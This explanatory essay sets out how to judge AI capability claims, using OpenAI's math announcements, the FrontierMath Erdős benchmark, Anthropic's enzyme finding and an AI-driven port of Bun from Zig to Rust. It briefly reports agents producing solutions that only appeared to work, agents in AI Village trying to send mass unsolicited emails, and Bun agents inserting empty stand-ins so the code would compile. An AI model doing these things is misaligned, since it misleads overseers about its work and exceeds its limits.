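| Paper on an accuracy alarm | AI reviewers | Authors of the original paper | Rejected, 1 out of 6 |

The projects were judged by very different standards. Apple had to decide whether a deliberately simple app was acceptable, while the authors judged the papers by the standard of a top conference. A panel of compiler engineers would also have rejected Carlini's compiler if they had judged it against the best in the field.

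The agents also did better where they had a dependable way to check their progress, but the four jobs differ in too many other ways to show that this was the cause. Repeating a job with a different way to check progress would be more informative. For instance, someone could run the compiler project again without GCC to compare against, or give a research agent a reviewer whose judgment had proved accurate on other papers.

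The two research runs don't establish a limit either, because they covered only two questions and two models. Kirgis and colleagues describe them as early evidence that current frontier models cannot solve open-ended AI research questions that take weeks. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. In August 2026 the team announced plans to repeat the experiment with more papers, newer models and better harnesses.

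### What one finished job supports

If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 2.5% to 100%. That range assumes the evaluators would also have reported a failure. If a company tries ten ambitious projects and describes only the one that worked, readers can't estimate the rate.

Human help makes it even harder to generalize from the result to new jobs. In one project that Kapoor and colleagues survey, researchers asked two programming agents to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both agents failed and produced solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. Claude Code, one of the two, succeeded when a person guided it, and its network could carry out calculations that were not in the training data. The guided run shows that a person and an agent can do this together, but a reader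 who saw only that run could easily think the agent had done it alone.

An agent can also get help from earlier work. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet company, used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100. The agent could rely on the original's extensive tests and on Vite, an existing tool that already provided much of what was needed. Building a comparable tool from scratch would probably cost more and might not succeed.

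A finished job therefore shows that the result is feasible with the model, harness, budget and help that the evaluators recorded, but not how much harder the job could get before the agent failed. For the app, a tester could look for that point by asking for apps that take payments or handle medical data, or by having the reviewers reject the first version. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the breathing app, so the agent never had to respond to any, a step at which Kapoor and colleagues think it could plausibly fail.

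## Claims of discovery: open mathematical problems and an enzyme system

When a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, the result shows, like a published app or a working compiler, that it can be done at least once. But companies can try a model on many open problems and announce only the ones it solves. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving any given problem, and a company tries it on 50. The chance of at least one success is

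1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

This is the pass@k formula with 50 different problems in place of 50 attempts at the same one. The company will very probably have a discovery to announce, even though the model fails 95% of the time.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called "a selection of ten results". Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but OpenAI did not disclose how many. Ten successes would be a success rate of 50% if the company had tried 20 problems, and 0.5% if it had tried 2,000.

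A correct proof stays correct however many failures came before it, so not knowing the number of failures doesn't weaken the claim that a model can produce new mathematics. But the number matters to anyone who wants to know how often the model succeeds, what a success costs or whether one model is better than another. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a commentator who says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, Astra looked further ahead than it was because it was the model OpenAI had tried on those problems.

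### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them, which listed 652 as open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) turned 68 of these into a benchmark for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

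Bloom picked the problems he thought most interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them, if a person had found it, would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. (Strictly, the benchmark has 68 conjectures from 65 problems, because a few problems supply more than one.)

The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture, and that the model hasn't redefined a term or assumed the conclusion. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

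A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Two successes in 68 give a success rate of 2.9%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 10%. From those totals alone, Astra's lead could easily be luck, because a model that solved 2.9% of such problems on average would score zero about 13% of the time. Epoch's further attempts with Astra make luck much less likely. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models tried each problem once, and all failed both.

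The further attempts also show that 3% poorly predicts Astra's chance of solving any particular problem. Its chance is close to 100% on those two problems and may be close to zero on most of the rest.

### Two, five or seventeen

In the further attempts, Epoch gave Astra larger budgets and varied the agent's set-up. Astra solved three more problems at least once, which brought its total to five. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

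One of the three additional problems, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets of them have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

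Astra had found this disproof during the benchmark run, but Epoch left it out of the score because the attempt cost $405. Epoch had calculated Astra's spending using another model's lower prices, so attempts ran well past $300.

Anyone quoting a success rate from this work can choose among three counts. The third comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, which also lists solutions by other people and other systems.

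| Problems solved | Share of 68 | Cost per solved problem | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, in one attempt each | 2.9% | About $10,000 | How often Astra solves such a problem on a $300 budget |
| 5, over all of Epoch's attempts | 7.4% | Over $44,000 | How many Astra can solve with the extra effort Epoch made |
| 17, by anyone, as of 29 October 2026 | 25% | Unknown | How many people and AI systems together have solved |

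The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, or about $10,000 each. All attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five, or over $44,000 each. If the larger sum includes the benchmark run, the three extra problems cost about $67,000 each. The successful attempts account for only about $4,600 of the total, so counting only those would understate the cost of discovery by a factor of almost fifty.

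Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300. So in these runs, larger budgets helped, but more attempts at the original budget would have added no solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom would like someone to measure this properly by varying the budget and the number of attempts separately.

Within about two months of the benchmark's release, other people or systems had solved 12 of the 63 problems that Astra had not, so the count of 17 does not establish a limit on AI.

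The Lean requirement may also hide some of a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The written proof had 18 pages, while the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. A model with the right idea for such a problem could easily spend $300 before finishing the formal proof.

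### Ten problems that already had solutions

The benchmark requires that problems be open, which guards against a mistake OpenAI made a year earlier. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom pointed out within days that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post, according to an unsigned account, Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026).

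The proofs were real, but other people had written them. GPT-5 had shown that it could search the literature well enough to match old papers to problems on a list of open questions. That ability helps mathematicians avoid working on problems that are already solved. To measure it, a tester would need to give the model problems with known published solutions, then count how many solutions it finds and how often it offers a paper that doesn't solve the problem.

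The 68 benchmark problems are less likely to have been solved in an overlooked paper, because mathematicians have given most of them a great deal of attention in recent decades. But if a problem is open, that only rules out the possibility that the model copied a complete solution. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts can need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

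This difficulty arose with OpenAI's ten results of August 2026. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had claimed that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. A proof can be correct and solve an open problem even if much of its method came from someone else.

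### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model, roughly 4,000, from which it published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

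Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not really a success rate. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) treats every family as a solved problem, although some contain only partial progress. Some results may also be wrong, which would make 9% too high. But OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it considered unimportant, which would make it too low.

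The success rate also depends on who chose the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself, because they were so specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. A model that writes its own questions could fill a list with ones it can answer, and its success rate would then be a poor guide to how it does on questions people bring to it.

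Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. This list would probably be more useful for finding the model's limits than another hundred proofs, because it would show whether the failures cluster in certain fields or kinds of argument.

OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company did not release the prompts or the amount of computing used on each problem, and Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until others can repeat it. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the exceptions to the usual procedure include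 two of the most striking claims, one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the other a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The average therefore gives little indication of how much computing those two took.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Readers have to check the rest themselves, and checking matters more because the papers were chosen from thousands of attempts. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes faulty proofs for the other 3,600. If reviewers miss the fault in 2% of those, 72 of the 472 proofs that pass will be wrong, or about 15%. Lean removes nearly all errors of this kind.

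Lean does not check that the formal statement matches the original question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe earlier work in which an AI agent took on an Erdős problem that could refer to any of three notions of density. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another; the third is still open. Lean accepted both results, so a mathematician had to decide what Erdős had meant.

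Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals came within 24 hours of the manuscripts' release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and that two others depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair proofs and others to clarify assumptions or correct a citation.

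Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts don't imply an error rate of 0.4%, because nobody could have checked every manuscript in a day. The denominator should be the number of manuscripts that somebody has examined carefully. By late November, Infobae reported that OpenAI had also corrected other manuscripts whose flaws invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

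Checking is slow partly because the writing is uneven. One mathematician found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before, while another said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

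The same model had already caused a dispute over credit. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. A Lean proof can't settle such a dispute because it shows only whether an argument is valid, not where the ideas came from.

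### An enzyme system that another group knew

A similar question arose in biology on 23 September, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for this enzyme lies beside a second gene of unknown function and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

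Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* how Anthropic's team told Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases. In about 21 hours, about 950 agent sessions collected more than 200,000 candidate genes. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* adds that the agents narrowed these to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to about 20 for closer study. One agent noticed the tandem repeats while reading the DNA around one of the genes.

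To judge the claim, it helps to ask separately whether the result is right, whether it is new and who contributed what.

The basic observation is probably right. One of the virus genomes has been public since 2021, so other biologists can look for the repeats themselves. Anthropic's scientists put the repeat region into bacteria and found that it produced small RNA molecules, as data from an earlier infection experiment had also shown. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs, and nobody yet knows what the system does. It may prove useful for gene editing, but so far it resembles CRISPR only in layout. No outside reviewers had assessed the paper when Anthropic released it.

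Anthropic also tested whether seven of its models could repeat the crucial step by giving them the relevant sequences and asking for a description. With the DNA in the prompt, the four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). When the same data came as files with a set of analysis tools, the rate for one model fell to 32%. In 39% of those attempts, the model never read a stretch of DNA long enough to include more than one repeat.

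This is a small targeted probe of the kind that discovery claims usually lack. It shows that some models can reliably identify the pattern when given the right stretch of DNA, but it doesn't measure how often they would find that stretch in a search through 200,000 genes.

The system's novelty is less certain. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme, along with a neighbouring region that codes for no protein, in a virus called MarsHill. Anthropic says the new findings are the repeats, their link to the second gene and the idea that the three parts form a family of systems.

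A scientist at the University of Copenhagen then said that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports. If the group already knew about the repeats, the finding was new to the published literature but not to the group.

Anthropic's researchers chose the type of enzyme, wrote the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory work. The agents did the search and decided which leads to follow. Other scientists had sequenced the viruses and recorded the infection data. So even by Anthropic's account, the agents worked autonomously in only one stage of the research, though an important one.

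The Copenhagen group's statement raises the possibility that Claude had help at this stage too. If the group's conversations with Claude entered the training data, the model might have learned from them that such repeats were worth looking for. That would resemble the Erdős claim of 2025, except that a search of published papers couldn't have revealed the help.

Some evidence supports an independent discovery. In the session's log, the agent remarks that it can see the repeats by eye, then counts them and measures their spacing. Yoon and colleagues also identified signals inside Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, that respond to repeated DNA, so the model could notice the pattern without having read about it. Neither finding rules out influence from training, because a model that had learned of the repeats might also look for them, count them and describe what it saw.

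The most direct check would be to search Anthropic's training data for the Copenhagen group's conversations. Anthropic could also rerun the whole original search several times with a model whose training ended before the group first shared its findings. If that model found the repeats, Claude would not have needed the group's help, although the group would still have known about them first.

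## How to read a capability claim

A statement such as "Veo 3 can solve mazes" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. It helps to rewrite any capability claim in a standard form before deciding whether to believe it:

> This system, with this harness and budget, succeeded in x of n trials on tasks chosen by this rule, judged by this method.

Stated in full, the DeepMind team's result is that Veo 3 found a legal route through 39 of 50 randomly generated 5×5 mazes in at least one of ten videos per maze. The prompts went through a service that rewrites them, and a program judged the routes by following a red circle. This wording makes clear that the result is not about first attempts or larger mazes.

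Each omission can lead readers to a different mistake. If the author doesn't identify the system exactly, readers may credit a product with the results of an unreleased version, or credit one model with the work of two. If the harness is missing, they can't tell whether a score for GPT-6 Astra is closer to 62.7% or 99.9%. If the budget is missing, they may mistake the best of ten attempts for a typical one.

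If a claim omits the sample size (n), its author can report only the successes. Even a stated n means little if the author chose the tasks after seeing the results. If the author doesn't explain how the answers were marked, a score of 75% on mazes may include routes that go through walls.

How much a gap matters depends on the kind of claim. Five kinds are common:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Usual error |
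|---|---|---|
| It can be done | One genuine success, with the conditions and any human help on record | Expecting the next attempt to succeed too |
| It is done reliably | Many trials on new tasks from the intended use, with every failure counted | Quoting the best of several attempts, or a short run of successes |
| It extends to a whole domain | A random sample of the domain's tasks, including formats the model did not train on | Treating one benchmark as the domain |
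| It stops at this point | Repeated trials on both sides of the point, and checks for other causes of failure | Blaming the model for a fault in the test |
| It cannot be done | A long, varied search by people with at least as much skill and access as any likely user | Giving up after a few prompts |

Authors often have evidence for one row and write a sentence that belongs to another.

### What evaluators should report

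Readers can complete the standard form only if evaluators publish the details. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every open-world evaluation in their survey lacked at least one of a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. The researchers make six recommendations.

Before the run, evaluators should state which ability they are testing (the construct) and what a success would imply. They should also do dry runs, because a fault in the harness can spoil the only real attempt. The two dry runs before the App Store experiment exposed several problems, which the team then fixed.

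During the run, people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test, as long as they record when, why and how they stepped in. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend live monitoring, for example by a second agent that flags anything odd. Reading the logs afterwards is too late to stop behaviour like that in the AI Village project, where agents pursuing open-ended goals together tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

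After the run, evaluators should analyse and publish the logs and report the cost. Outsiders can use the logs to check the evaluators' account and look for things they missed. Cost figures help readers judge whether a bigger budget would have taken the agent further. Kapoor and colleagues would also like evaluators to report, where feasible, a success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, beside the best result.

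None of the six recommendations covers how the evaluators chose the job or how many other jobs they tried and dropped. Evaluators could fix this by announcing the job publicly before the agent starts.

### Reliable for whom

A success rate from many trials still belongs to a particular mix of tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argued that a claim of reliability should name the users and conditions it covers. Software engineers call a user's mix of requests an operational profile. If p is the share of requests of a certain kind, and f is the model's failure rate on that kind, the user's overall failure rate is the sum over all kinds:

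failure rate = Σ p × f

Suppose a model fails on 1% of letters and 20% of tax questions. A user whose requests are 95% letters and 5% tax questions will see it fail about 2% of the time. A user whose requests are 20% letters and 80% tax questions will see it fail about 16% of the time. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would show a 10.5% failure rate, which is wrong for both users. If failures are independent, the first user has a 67% chance of making 20 requests without a failure, and the second has a 3% chance.

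The two users may also disagree about what counts as a failure, for instance over the tone of an email.

Zhao separates testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often they will cause failures. The classic example is Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults observed would each cause a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years would prevent 0.2. A long list of a model's mistakes is therefore useful to people who want to fix them, but a user can learn very little from it about reliability.

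Zhao proposes a research programme and does not claim to have a tested method. A company could not test its model on every customer's mix of requests, but it could publish a failure rate for each kind of task and let customers weight the rates by their own mix. It would have to measure the rates again after any substantial change to the model.

### From scores to a general ability

A claim about a whole domain is harder to support, because training can improve a model's results on a test without improving the wider ability. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in programming in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. In SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench, 46% of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django. The researchers took open models that other teams had trained on solutions to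 SWE-bench-style problems and gave them three other tasks in Django's code: writing a missing function, finishing a half-written one and repairing a broken one.

The training helped little or not at all with other work on the same code, which suggests that it had not made the models better programmers in general. When the researchers trained models directly on one of the three jobs, the models did not improve on the other two.

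The comparison is a little unfair to the trained models, because they were trained to search and edit code over many steps with tools but were tested with no tools and only one attempt. They were also fairly small, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that developers who report gains across many kinds of benchmark have better evidence of general progress. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a higher SWE-bench score as proof that a model is better at coding in general.

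The paper also traces how one claim became broader. The developers of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, reported results on eight coding-related tasks, five of them similar to SWE-bench, and summarised them as exceptional performance in coding. Another company's blog then cited the model's 67% on SWE-bench, compared with 54.6% for GPT-4.1, as evidence that Chinese models were "winning".

Researchers often look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) points out that larger models do better on almost everything, so the main "ability" that factor analysis extracts may be little more than a measure of size, even when researchers use many benchmarks. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores also rise together, because both depend on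 age.

Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences a few abilities, and these influence its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the statistical model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size.

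If someone argues that a benchmark predicts success at a certain job, the strength of their evidence depends on which models they compared. Across models of very different sizes, benchmark scores and job performance could correlate even if the benchmark and the job had no particular skill in common. The evidence would be more convincing if, among models of similar size, the ones with higher scores also did the job better.

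### Spending 500 trials in two stages

Someone testing a model for a practical purpose needs both breadth and depth. A sensible plan is to start with a wide range of tasks, find where the results are mixed or surprising, and then run many trials on new tasks in those areas.

Suppose an evaluator has 500 trials to test a model that extracts figures from business documents. She spends 200 on the sweep, with five documents of each of 40 kinds. The model gets all five right for 33 kinds, some right for five kinds and none right for two. She chooses three of the seven problem kinds for the second stage:

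| Kind of document | Result in the sweep | Second stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten invoices | 2 of 5 | 100 new invoices | 71 right |
| Long tables | 3 of 5 | 30 new tables at each of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 rows | 30, 29, 22, 9 and 1 right |
| Pages scanned sideways | 0 of 5 | 25 new pages, each scanned sideways and upright | 2 right sideways, 24 right upright |

The 100 invoices give a success rate of 71%, within about 9 percentage points. On the tables, success falls to 50% at around 115 rows, a difficulty threshold that an adaptive procedure could find with fewer trials. The scans reveal a region of failure, and because the same pages appear both upright and at an angle, the angle must be the cause. A demonstration with upright pages and short tables would have shown almost none of this.

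She should leave the sweep's results out of these estimates, because she used them to decide where to look. Suppose the model's true success rate were 80% on all 40 kinds. With five trials each, about two kinds would still score two out of five or worse by bad luck. If she reported those scores, she would be reporting two weaknesses that don't exist. A hundred new trials on each would give results close to 80%.

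Adding the unlucky five trials to a hundred new ones would lower the estimate by only about two points. If she could run only 20 new trials, adding the five would lower it by eight or nine. Leaving them out avoids the problem.

The second stage also needs new tasks, not just new attempts at the old ones. If the answer key for one of the original invoices was wrong, the model would be marked wrong on that invoice every time, even when it answered correctly.

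This design has two weaknesses. A kind of document that the model gets right 80% of the time has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score in the sweep, in which case the evaluator won't test it again. She could reserve some trials for the documents that matter most to users, whatever their first score. The overall success rate across the 500 trials is also meaningless, because she deliberately spent most of the second stage on difficult documents. To estimate a customer's failure rate, she has to weight the failure rate for each kind of document by how often that customer uses it.

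### A fresh claim: half a million lines in 11 days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July 2026, Jarred Sumner described how AI agents had translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, in which programmers manage memory themselves. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. He discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

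In the standard form, his claim is that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, working in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, succeeded in its only reported attempt at a job chosen by the one expert engineer who supervised it. The work used up to 64 copies of the model at once and about $165,000 of computing at public prices. Success was judged mainly by Bun's own tests.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for turning Zig into Rust, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows, which are programmed loops that hand out work to agents. Typically, one agent wrote a piece of code, two others looked for bugs in it and a fourth fixed them. The reviewing agents saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. After the translation, the agents worked through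 about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests, until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed them when they went wrong. Near the start, the agents ran commands that interfered with each other's work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they put empty stand-ins in place of some of the functions that wouldn't compile.

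It is well established that the port can be done. The test suite makes almost 1.4 million checks on one platform, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which suggests that Anthropic ships the new version. Prisma, which runs a service on Bun, describes a script that ran out of memory on the old version but stayed at around 118 megabytes on the new one.

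Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is a harsh critic who had fallen out with the Bun team. Yet Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, admits that he hadn't thought the technology was ready for the rewrite, and adds, "But he did it".

Kelley has a good objection to how Sumner judged the result. Sumner wanted to leave Zig because of persistent bugs, which the test suite had evidently failed to catch, so why trust it to catch the errors in a million lines of new code that no person had fully reviewed? Sumner did read a lot of the code himself, and two agents checked every line. But he also reports 19 known regressions, or things the port broke, all of which his team has since fixed.

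Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an "assert" statement always carries out the instruction inside it. The Rust statement the agents used drops that instruction from released versions, so one feature worked in the developers' builds but broke for users.

Nobody knows how many such errors remain. Bun 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, but that total doesn't show how many came from the port. According to Bun's release notes, version 1.4 passes 1,517 more Node.js tests than version 1.3 did. Outsiders wrote those tests for Node.js, the program Bun is meant to replace, but the Bun team runs them on every change and works to pass them. So the improvement is better evidence that people can keep developing the new code than that the translation was accurate.

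The 11 days and the $165,000 cover the work up to 14 May, when the tests passed and Sumner merged the new code. As Willison noted, the first stable version came out 14 weeks later, on 20 August, although it also contained many new features. Sumner's estimate that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year is plausible but untested.

One success doesn't show how often such ports work, and this job was unusually favourable. The old code specified what almost every line of the new code should do. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions without changes. The supervisor had also written the original program. The result is weak evidence about software that has no earlier version to copy, or about a company whose engineers no longer understand their own code.

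The most informative next experiment would be to port several other projects and hide part of each test suite from the agents. Repeating the Bun port would be less useful, because the finished Rust code is public and newer models may have learned from it. The evaluators would choose perhaps ten projects in advance, set aside a random quarter of each project's tests, and put engineers who had not written the code in charge. The number of completed ports would give a first estimate of reliability, and the hidden tests would answer much of Kelley's objection. If the ports passed nearly all the hidden tests, the agents' translations would be accurate well beyond the tests they could see. If the ports passed the visible tests but failed many of the hidden ones, a company with a thin test suite would have good reason not to attempt a port this way.
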